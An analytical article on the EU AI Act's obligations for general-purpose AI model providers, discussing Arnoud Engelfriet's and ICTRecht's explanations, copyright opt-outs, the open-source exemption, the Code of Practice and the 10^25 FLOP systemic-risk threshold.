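# Arnoud Engelfriet on general-purpose AI models and their obligations under the EU AI Act

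## Engelfriet's work and the AI Act's separate rules for models

Arnoud Engelfriet is a Dutch computer scientist and IT lawyer who explains the European Union's AI Act to companies and their lawyers. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for others, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Chatbot providers must make sure users are told that they are talking to a machine. A separate chapter deals with general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large trained models behind products such as ChatGPT. It puts duties on the companies that make these models, regardless of how customers use them.

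### Engelfriet and his texts

Engelfriet has worked where computing and law meet since 1993. His staff profile, ICTRecht's *Arnoud Engelfriet*, lists ten years as intellectual-property counsel at Philips and qualifications as a Dutch and European patent attorney. The speaker biography from WordCamp Nederland (2024) lists nine years at Philips and dates his move to ICTRecht, an Amsterdam legal consultancy, to 2008. He is now its Chief Knowledge Officer and leads its training arm. He has blogged about IT law every working day since 2007, lectures at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and started CAICO, a certified course for AI compliance officers. ICTRecht sells advice and training on the AI Act, and even its one-page timetable of the law, *AI Act Roadmap*, advertises both. The firm therefore earns more when companies worry about the Act, which is a reason for caution when it describes a duty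 as heavy.

Engelfriet's main signed text on the Act is a handbook, *AI and Algorithms*. The first English edition (Engelfriet, 2024) was published on 2 January 2024, a few weeks after the political deal on the Act and months before its formal adoption. The revised edition (Engelfriet and Takens, 2025) covers the final law. General-purpose models are not its main subject. In the edition from the American publisher Technics, seven of the ten chapters follow, in order, the seven requirements of the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and no chapter title mentions general-purpose models. The bookseller's description of the revised edition includes the "implications of using GPAI systems", a topic that concerns the customers who use them.

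Two shorter signed works cover subjects related to the model rules. Engelfriet and D.J.G. Visser wrote a 2024 article in the journal *Auteursrecht* on whether authors can effectively opt out of text and data mining, which is relevant to the copyright duties of model makers. *AI (Act) en auteursrecht* (2024) cites that article. In *Kun je AI vertrouwen voor juridisch werk?* (2025), Caspers, Engelfriet and colleagues tested chatbots on 75 legal questions and briefly discussed the AI Act. The firm, ICTRecht, explains the model rules in an undated factsheet, *De AI Act*. The factsheet names no author, so the views in it count as the firm's.

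### A model and a system

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, produced by training. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To turn a model into a product, called an AI system, a company has to add at least an interface, and usually also filters, stored instructions and a connection to other software. For example, ChatGPT is a system built on the model GPT. The German chamber of commerce and industry, DIHK, also describes a working AI system as a model combined with a user interface. One system can contain several models. The *GenAI compliance FAQ* from the Dutch interior ministry, MinBZK, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can run on gpt-5.4, gpt-5.4-mini and others.

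ICTRecht's factsheet usefully describes general-purpose AI as the "engine" of AI systems. But it also gives ChatGPT as an example of a large language model and says the Act calls such models general-purpose AI. This is harmless in conversation, but in law it confuses two sets of duties, because OpenAI is responsible for GPT under the rules for models and for ChatGPT under the rules for systems. Caspers and colleagues, whose report Engelfriet signed, also use the terms loosely, introducing ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini as "AI systems" and elsewhere calling them models.

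An organisation's obligations depend on this distinction, as a hypothetical hiring assistant illustrates. OpenAI trains a GPT model and offers it to European customers through a programming interface. OpenAI is the *provider* of the model because it developed the model and put it on the EU market under its own name, and it would be the provider even if it charged nothing. A software firm in Utrecht then connects the model to a database of vacancies, writes instructions for it, adds a screen for recruiters and sells the package under its own brand as a hiring assistant. The Utrecht firm is the provider of an AI system, and because that system builds on a model, the firm is also a *downstream provider* under the Act. A hospital that subscribes to the assistant, and whose personnel officers use it to sort applications, is the *deployer*.

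Sorting job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Utrecht firm therefore has to put its assistant through a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements) before selling it, and the hospital has to assign trained people to oversee it. OpenAI doesn't have to do either for this product, but it has to give the Utrecht firm documentation good enough for the firm to meet its own obligations.

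One company can hold more than one of these roles. With ChatGPT, OpenAI provides both the model and the system. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the two providers can also be different companies, and that duties may apply at both levels. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the chain more finely, into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Commission calls fine-tuners, who train an existing model further, *downstream modifiers*, and only some of them take on a model provider's duties.

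### The trouble with the pyramid

Most introductions to the AI Act draw it as a pyramid, which ICTRecht calls "not entirely correct". Banned practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems, then systems that only need to be transparent, and finally everything the law doesn't regulate. In ICTRecht's description of the pyramid, the rules get stricter the more a system harms human dignity.

The pyramid doesn't fit the AI Act in two respects. First, it has only one place for each product, but the transparency rules overlap with the other layers. If the Utrecht hiring assistant also chats with applicants, it is a high-risk system and must tell them that it is a machine. Second, general-purpose AI doesn't fit into the pyramid. ICTRecht points to separate rules for it on transparency and documentation, with extra rules for models that carry systemic risk.

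The AI Act's risk categories depend on a system's intended use. An AI that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of that use, while the same technique in a music app is not. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to classify. The factsheet's example is ChatGPT, which can assess a CV but is not clearly a recruitment system. Lawmakers therefore regulated the model's maker, under what ICTRecht calls a lighter regime, and left the use-based rules to apply further down the chain, where somebody has chosen a use.

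Other writers describe the structure in much the same way. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, calls the rules for models a "parallel regime". In the Dutch journal *Computerrecht*, de Weerd (2025) calls them a new, self-standing framework. The objection therefore holds on its main point.

ICTRecht writes in its factsheet that checking general-purpose AI for high-risk or prohibited uses makes no sense, because it has no fixed purpose. That is reasonable for a bare model, but for a system such as ChatGPT it goes further than the law. A chatbot's versatility makes it hard to classify, but the Act doesn't exempt versatile products. Article 75 expressly provides for general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If national authorities suspect that such a system breaks the rules, the article lets them act together with the AI Office,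 the Commission's supervisor for models. One point that de Weerd singles out as unclear is whether the list of banned practices applies to general-purpose systems.

It is not established whether Engelfriet makes the pyramid objection under his own name. The factsheet is unsigned, and his position at the firm does not make him its author. The firm is also inconsistent about the pyramid. ICTRecht's cheat sheet *AI Act* sorts AI by risk level in the familiar way and mentions the separate model rules only in a footnote.

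### How the model rules got into the Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. CERRE describes the original framework as technologically neutral and tied to context, meaning that it regulated systems by their purpose, whatever technique they used, and held the provider of each system responsible. A model with no specific purpose was therefore only a component, and its supplier had no obligations.

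ICTRecht writes that ChatGPT then "suddenly" appeared in the middle of the legislative process, and that lawmakers decided at once to regulate this kind of AI as well. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, likewise write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems caught EU legislators off guard in 2023. But the Council, where the member states sit, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. As Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* recounts, that position already had obligations for providers of general-purpose *systems*, which was too soon for ChatGPT to have prompted them.

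ChatGPT did change the target and the urgency of the legislation. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a tiered regime for "foundation models", a term for large models that others can adapt to many tasks. According to CMS, further proposals for "very capable foundation models" and for general-purpose systems used at scale circulated during the final negotiations in December 2023. The compromise dropped the word "foundation" and kept "general-purpose AI model" and "general-purpose AI system" as separate terms, with Articles 51 to 56 covering the models. According to Tech Policy Press, the result was baseline duties for every model, lighter ones for open-source models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

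### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies whether the maker offers the model as a download or through a programming interface. Such models typically train on large amounts of data with self-supervision, learning by predicting missing parts of their training material, but the definition does not require this. Models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping stay outside the definition until it puts them on the market.

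The Act gives no unit for measuring "significant generality", and de Weerd counts the question of which models qualify among the Act's uncertainties. The Commission tried to settle the question in its non-binding guidelines of 18 July 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's summary of the guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and if it can generate language, as text or audio, or can produce images or video from text.

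A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale. Training takes about six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one billion parameters reaches the 10^23 threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. One with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of the smallest Llama 3 model that Meta released in April 2024, reaches 7.2 × 10^23, about seven times the threshold. A model of that size runs on a good laptop. The test therefore covers far more than the few models that make the news, and Quinn Emanuel warns that it may also cover specialised products whose makers never considered them general-purpose.

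The compute threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to play chess or transcribe speech exceeds it but doesn't qualify, because the model can do only one narrow task. A model below the threshold may still qualify if it is general enough. CERRE doubts that training compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, measure of how risky a model is. That criticism is weaker against this threshold, which only helps to establish that a model is general, than against the second threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the European Commission describes as a way to capture the most advanced models.

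Both thresholds count the total number of operations over the whole of training, so a slow computer that runs for a year can cross them as well as a fast one that runs for a week. The notation causes confusion because it can make the thresholds look like measures of speed. Quinn Emanuel speaks of operations "per second", and ICTRecht writes "FLOPS", the usual abbreviation for a computer's speed.

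### The dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025. Models placed on the EU market from that date had to comply at once, while providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Houthoff's *AI Act* (2025), a client note from a Dutch law firm, gives both dates. Closely related models can have different deadlines. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and so has until August 2027 to bring it into line, but GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had no grace period.

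For the first year of the rules, the Commission could not fine model providers that ignored them. It gained that power, and the power to demand access to models, on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported on the size of the unit that would evaluate the models.

By then the EU had already revised the Act through the Digital Omnibus of 2026, the first major change to its implementation. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a summary by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, describes later deadlines for some requirements, simpler obligations for smaller organisations, and tighter restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The delays mainly help makers of high-risk systems. The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers still took effect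 on the date in the original Act.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus did not change the core duties of model providers or their 2027 deadline. Its most relevant change for them was that the AI Office would also supervise AI systems whose provider had made the underlying model, so it would oversee ChatGPT as well as GPT. ICTRecht's 2024 timetable still gives the correct start date for the model duties, August 2025, but the dates for high-risk systems have since been pushed back.

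## What every model provider must do, and the Code of Practice

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model for the authorities, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's online text *Article 53*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the 2024 wording after the Digital Omnibus. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet these duties.

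Engelfriet analysed the copyright duty in his 2024 article with Dirk Visser, a Leiden professor of intellectual property. The article explains what a workable copyright rule would need, which gives readers a way to assess the Code. It was published a year and a half before the Code, so it doesn't cover the final text or Meta's refusal to sign.

### Engelfriet's doubts about the opt-out

Training a model involves copying enormous amounts of text and images. EU copyright law has allowed such copying since 2019 under an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of data to find patterns. The exception covers commercial use if the miner has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine it. For works online, that reservation (the "opt-out") must be machine-readable.

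Engelfriet and Visser (2024), in *Werkt de mijnwerk opt-out voor mijn werk?*, doubt that this can work in practice. The best-known tool is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should not visit. A publisher can use it to block crawlers by name, which misses every crawler launched later, or to block all of them, which also removes the site from Google and Bing. Die Zeit, Le Monde and The Guardian wrote their reservations into the file as comments, which software is meant to skip. Engelfriet and Visser don't expect these comments to hold up well in court. Publishers have proposed better protocols, but no AI company had joined the discussion of the most promising one, from 2022.

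Engelfriet and Visser's main objection is that if an opt-out only counts when it follows a standard both sides accept, AI companies can defeat it by accepting none. They find it hard to believe that lawmakers wanted this, and they thought the AI Act might decide the matter. But they were not enthusiastic about the likely result. They expect rightsholders to opt out en masse once a standard exists, which would in effect end the exception. Start-ups, unlike established companies, do not already have their data and cannot afford licences.

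They wrote that the coming law would require providers to publish their copyright policy, but Article 53 only requires providers to have one.

### Documentation for authorities and for customers

Annex XI of the Act requires the technical documentation to cover at least the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices in training, the origin and selection of the data, the computing power used and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must also record how it tested the model and the results. It gives this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities only when they ask, so a model can be on sale for years before an official reads it.

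Companies that build on the model get a different, shorter set of information, described in Annex XII. It covers the model's tasks, the hardware and software it works with, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. This information must give the companies a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations.

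The phrase "a good understanding" is the weak point, because the Act has no measure of it and lets providers protect their trade secrets. Annex XII also doesn't list evaluation results. The Utrecht firm with the hiring assistant would want to know how often the model misjudges CVs from different groups of applicants, but a provider could answer with a general warning about bias and argue that it had disclosed the limitation.

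In its factsheet, ICTRecht treats the two sets of documentation as one, saying that customers can look everything up in extensive technical documentation. That describes the purpose of the rule well enough, but the extensive file is for the authorities, and customers have no right to it.

### A policy is not the same as compliance

In *De AI-Verordening, de Code of Practice en het auteursrecht* (2026), Bernt Hugenholtz, an emeritus professor at the University of Amsterdam, points out that Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, but does not, strictly speaking, require them to comply with it. He thinks they probably also have to carry out the policy in good faith. But no company policy can settle every vague or contradictory detail of European copyright law, much of which consists of directives that each member state has turned into its own law. A single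 infringement therefore doesn't prove that a provider has breached the AI Act, and having a good policy is no defence against a copyright claim.

The duty has already influenced the courts. Some German scholars argued that the mining exception was never meant for AI training. Courts in Hamburg (2024) and Munich (2025) rejected that argument and cited Article 53, which would make little sense if the exception did not apply to training. The Munich court added that the exception doesn't allow a model to memorise the works. ICTRecht's factsheet says the AI Act adds only transparency requirements for scraping training data from the web. This omits the duty of general-purpose model providers to identify and respect opt-outs.

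Lawyers disagree most about models trained outside Europe, which include most of the popular ones. Copyright is territorial, so American law normally governs copying in the United States. Yet recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the policy duty to every provider on the EU market, wherever the training took place. Hugenholtz sets out three readings:

- João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, gives that passage no legal force, because a recital cannot create a rule that the articles lack. The policy then only has to cover EU copyright law where that law already applies.
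- Malte Stieper and Michael Denga, in a study for the EU, treat the duty as a condition for selling in Europe. Giuseppe Abbamonte, a senior Commission official, agrees. On this view a provider needs a policy that meets EU standards even for training in California.
- Hugenholtz suggests a middle way, in which providers must respect European opt-outs everywhere but need not follow the rest of EU copyright law abroad.

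The third reading is the most practical. It fits the words "in particular" that Article 53 uses for opt-outs, and a developer in India would not have to learn all of European copyright law. It is still a compromise between a recital and an article, and only the EU Court of Justice can decide whether the recital counts.

It is also uncertain whether an author could sue over a missing policy. The duty falls under administrative law, so the Commission enforces it, and breaching it is not in itself copyright infringement. Some German commentators think private claims are possible, while others, including Alexander Peukert, who helped chair the work on the Code's copyright chapter, disagree. The Act gives downstream providers, but not authors, a right to complain.

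### The public summary of training content

Under the fourth duty, providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of what they trained on, using a template that the Commission issued on 24 July 2025. This is the only duty whose result everybody can read. Providers name the large public datasets, state whether they licensed data or used customers' data, and list the web domains they scraped most. Large companies list the top 10% of domains by volume of content, and smaller companies can list fewer.

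The summary gives an author limited help. A photographer may discover that a provider scraped the site that hosts her pictures, but not which pictures it took. If she publishes on a small site outside the top 10%, she may learn nothing. The template limits detail to protect trade secrets, so the summary is more useful as a starting point for questions than as evidence in court.

### When the duties begin, and models that stay in-house

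For a new model, the duties begin when the provider places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the usual ways to do this: offering the model as a download, through a programming interface or cloud service, or inside a chatbot or app. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain those models or make them forget data where that is impossible or disproportionately difficult, but they must then use their copyright policy and training summary to disclose and justify the gap.

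Under the guidelines, a model that a company trains and keeps for itself also counts as placed on the market if the company uses it in processes that are essential for serving customers, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that handles all its claims with its own general-purpose model would therefore be a model provider, but a laboratory that tries out an unreleased model on its staff's meeting notes would not. It is less clear whether the laboratory would be a provider if it used that model to write the code of its commercial chatbot, because that depends on what "essential" means.

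The Commission's reading is open to challenge. The Act defines making a model available as *supplying* it for distribution or use on the EU market, and a company that keeps a model in-house does not supply it to anyone. The Act separately covers a provider's "own use" of AI systems, but not of models. The Commission relies on recital 97, which exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights. It is a fair argument that this exemption would be pointless if internal use never counted. But recital 97, like recital 106, can only explain a rule, not add one.

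ICTRecht's rule of thumb is that the research exemption ends, "roughly", when a model goes into production. For the insurer, this leads to the same result as the guidelines.

### The open-source exemption and Llama

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documentation, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

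ICTRecht states the exemption too broadly. Its factsheet says that open-source systems and models are in principle exempt from the AI Act unless they involve prohibited practices or high-risk uses. That is close to the rule for systems, but a small company that relied on it when releasing an open general-purpose model could miss two duties that still apply in full.

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters, along with information on its architecture and how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. The guidelines also count less obvious forms of payment, such as offering the model only on a website with paid advertising. The licence may require credit to the maker and include proportionate safety restrictions, but it may not limit the model to research or require a separate licence above a certain number of users.

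That last condition is a problem for Meta, which has long called its Llama models open source. The Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. In May 2025, a group of members of the European Parliament asked the Commission for guidance on what counts as open-source AI, citing a critique of Llama's licence (Sippel, Gregorová and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines that followed in July don't name Llama, but their example of a disqualifying user threshold closely matches its licence. They have no exception for restrictions that affect few companies, so it may not help Meta to argue that its clause affects only a handful of giant competitors.

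The licence for Llama 4 has a second problem. As IO+ reported, it denies people living in the EU and companies based there the rights to these multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The guidelines allow user verification for safety but not unfair discrimination by country of origin. It is also unclear whether the restriction keeps Llama 4 off the European market, since the licence lets Europeans use products that other companies build on it.

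Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source*, discusses the theory that Meta insists on calling Llama open source because of the Act's exemption. Calling a model open source isn't enough to exempt it, and under the Commission's reading, Meta owes the full documentation for every Llama model within the Act's scope.

### The Code of Practice and its legal effect

Independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,400 stakeholders, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all model providers, while the third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk.

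Signing a code of practice is legally voluntary, although one of ICTRecht's overviews lists complying with such codes among the obligations of model providers. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by a Dutch AI policy organisation, more accurately describes the Code as the default way to demonstrate compliance. Hugenholtz calls such codes "quasi-voluntary", and the guidelines do give providers reasons to sign. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine in view of commitments they have kept. Other providers must report what they do instead and explain why it is enough, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, so the Code serves as a yardstick for them too. They can also expect more requests for information.

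Signing the Code of Practice does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies. Only European harmonised standards can do that, and the Code is a stopgap until they exist.

PONT Data&Privacy's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the core of the Transparency chapter, a standard Model Documentation Form. The form combines the contents of both annexes and marks which items are for the AI Office, for national authorities or for downstream providers. Signatories also undertake to answer a downstream provider's request for further information, normally within 14 days, a deadline that Article 53 does not set.

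The Copyright chapter contains five measures. Signatories write an internal policy and assign responsibility for it. Publishing a summary is encouraged but not required. They promise not to bypass technical protections such as paywalls, and to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites. They also set up a contact point for complaints, though Hugenholtz notes that the Code doesn't specify what they must do when a complaint is justified.

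The Code partly addresses Engelfriet and Visser's concerns about opt-outs. Signatories must obey robots.txt, which the two considered badly suited to expressing an opt-out, but they must also recognise other machine-readable protocols that are international standards or that rightsholders use widely. According to Hugenholtz, wide use among rightsholders can be enough, which makes it harder for AI companies to defeat an opt-out by ignoring every new protocol. The Code also addresses the publisher's dilemma by encouraging, but not requiring, companies with search engines to make sure that opting out of mining doesn't make a site harder to find.

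Under the remaining measure, signatories promise to build safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training material, and to forbid infringing use in their terms. Hugenholtz considers this measure the most remarkable part of the chapter, because it goes further than the mining rules and possibly further than EU copyright law as a whole.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

According to the newsletter item *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, the Code had 29 signatories in early 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations.

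In February 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the planned Code "unworkable and infeasible", as Agence Europe reported in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025). On 18 July, eight days after the Code was published, Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign it. Meta's reasons, as quoted by Euronews (2025), were that the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

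The second reason has some basis in the Copyright chapter, which calls for safeguards on a model's output. Article 53 requires a copyright policy, with emphasis on opt-outs, and doesn't mention such safeguards. Hugenholtz, who has no stake in Meta's case, also finds that this measure goes beyond existing copyright rules. But a voluntary code may ask for more than the law does, and Meta could have signed the other chapters, one of which xAI signed.

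The complaint about uncertainty is weaker. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reports the EU's position that companies outside the Code must show compliance by other means and may face more scrutiny. Meta still has the same four duties, and it must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate without knowing in advance which ones the office will accept.

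## The systemic-risk category, its compute threshold and enforcement

The AI Act places its heaviest model duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, its term for large-scale harm that can arise from the most capable models and spread across the EU. Most models enter this category because of their training compute.

Engelfriet's own view of the category, or of compute as its measure, is not established. In TechTarget's *What business leaders should know about EU AI Act compliance*, an interview about his handbook, he discusses the Act's effects on innovation, risk management and ethical AI. His firm, ICTRecht, covers systemic risk in a line or two. Its factsheet refers readers to Article 55 for the extra rules, and an overview says that "large" models with systemic risk need additional evaluations and safeguards. The brevity is understandable, since few of the firm's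 clients will train such a model. But the word "large" can mislead, because the legal test is what a model can do, and its size is only evidence of that.

### Two routes into the category

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. That is a hundred times the level at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

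The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk category by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, which has to include reasons and the relevant facts.

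Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and the number of registered end users.

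Article 52 of the European Parliament and Council's *Verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2024), the Dutch text of the Act, sets the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition, or after the provider learns that it will. The deadline can therefore expire long before release. A company that plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows from its own plan that the model will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects in its guidelines that the company will estimate the training compute before the run starts.

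When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model exceeds the threshold but, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must substantiate this argument, and under the guidelines the extra duties apply while the Commission considers it. The argument is probably strongest for a new model that slightly exceeds 10^25 but performs far below the leading models, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

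A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before it can ask again.

### Llama 3.1 and the number of models above the line

The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per parameter per token, shows where a real model falls. Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters and training data of about 15.6 trillion tokens:

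6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model in the same family, trained on roughly the same amount of data, comes to about 6.6 × 10^24 and stays below it, so only the larger of the two is a systemic-risk model. The larger model gets no open-source exemption, whatever its licence, but Meta has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

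The formula only estimates compute for the main training run. The guidelines also include later training by the provider and the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and they allow estimates to be up to 30% off. These differences don't change the result for Llama 3.1 405B, but a model with a formula estimate of 9 × 10^24 could fall on either side of the threshold.

Counts of the models above the compute threshold differ widely. Tech Jack Solutions, citing the research group Epoch AI's database, counted 12 "notable" models in April 2026. The compliance guide *High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)* counted about 25 worldwide that month, including Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. The guide is not a strong source, since it puts GPT-4 at around 10^26 operations, several times the usual estimate. Both counts are probably too low, because Epoch AI had already identified more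 than 30 such models by June 2025. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which is a better basis for legal advice than any of these counts.

### The extra duties and the Safety and Security chapter

Article 55 adds four duties to those that every model provider has. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

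The Act gives little more detail, but the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out ten commitments. A signatory first writes a framework for identifying, analysing and limiting systemic risks. It must have this ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. For every model it must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights.

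For each risk, the signatory defines tiers, usually based on what the model can do, and decides in advance which tier is acceptable. It then tests the model, usually with the help of independent evaluators, and may only go ahead if the result stays within the acceptable tier by a sufficient margin. For example, a developer might decide that a model needs further safeguards if it can plan and carry out an intrusion into a well-defended company network without help. If testing shows that the model is close to this point, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. The signatory reports the results to the AI Office when the model goes on sale.

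The chapter also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the signatory learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

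Commitment 8 concerns the provider's internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and providing assurance that this management works. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the provider must promote a healthy risk culture. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist.

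The chapter's main weakness is that companies set their own limits. The AI Office can object to a lax tier, but the developer proposes it, runs many of the tests and writes the report. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several European organisations, together with researchers such as Stuart Russell, made a similar complaint in an open letter in November 2026. They argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

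### Compute as a measure of risk

The most common complaint about the threshold is that it is outdated. When lawmakers agreed on 10^25 in late 2023, it captured models of roughly GPT-4's class. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number, but it had not committed to doing so. A threshold meant for the most advanced models now also applies to models well behind them, whose makers must either meet the extra duties or argue that they should be exempt.

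The threshold also misses capable models. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model behind the chatbot that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, yet the model competed with the best American ones of its time. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that DeepSeek's rise led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold.

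CERRE objects that the threshold departs from the Act's technological neutrality and doubts that compute measures risk well. One reason for the doubt is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's output and acquires much of its ability for far less compute. Another is that newer models improve by spending more computation on each answer, which does not count as training. The European Commission accepts part of this criticism. It says in its explanation of the rules that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

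Changing the threshold would not solve both problems. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude many outdated models but also more of the efficient ones, and lowering it to cover DeepSeek-V3 would also cover dozens of models that nobody considers dangerous.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, defends the threshold as imperfect but the best method currently available. Its main practical advantage is that it can be applied early. Companies plan and reserve computing power in advance, so they should know before development ends whether a model will exceed the threshold, as Pinsent Masons points out. Benchmark scores only exist after training, and a developer can train a model to improve them. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can rebut, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

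These replies justify using compute as a first filter, but they are less convincing as a defence of keeping the threshold where it is. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. It does so through a delegated act, which doesn't need a new law but which Parliament or the Council can block. This power doesn't help a company caught by an outdated threshold unless the Commission uses it. Likewise, the designation route only works if the AI Office notices an efficient model in time and has the staff to build a case.

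### The vagueness of "systemic risk"

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect must come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. De Weerd finds it unclear which kinds of risk this covers. Harm to "society as a whole" could include anything from a bioweapon to the decline of local newspapers. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues more broadly that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, and makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category.

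The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls the definition of a systemic-risk model a tautology, because a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, and it has those if it matches the most advanced models. On this view, the Commission has enough discretion to conduct industrial policy by choosing which models to designate.

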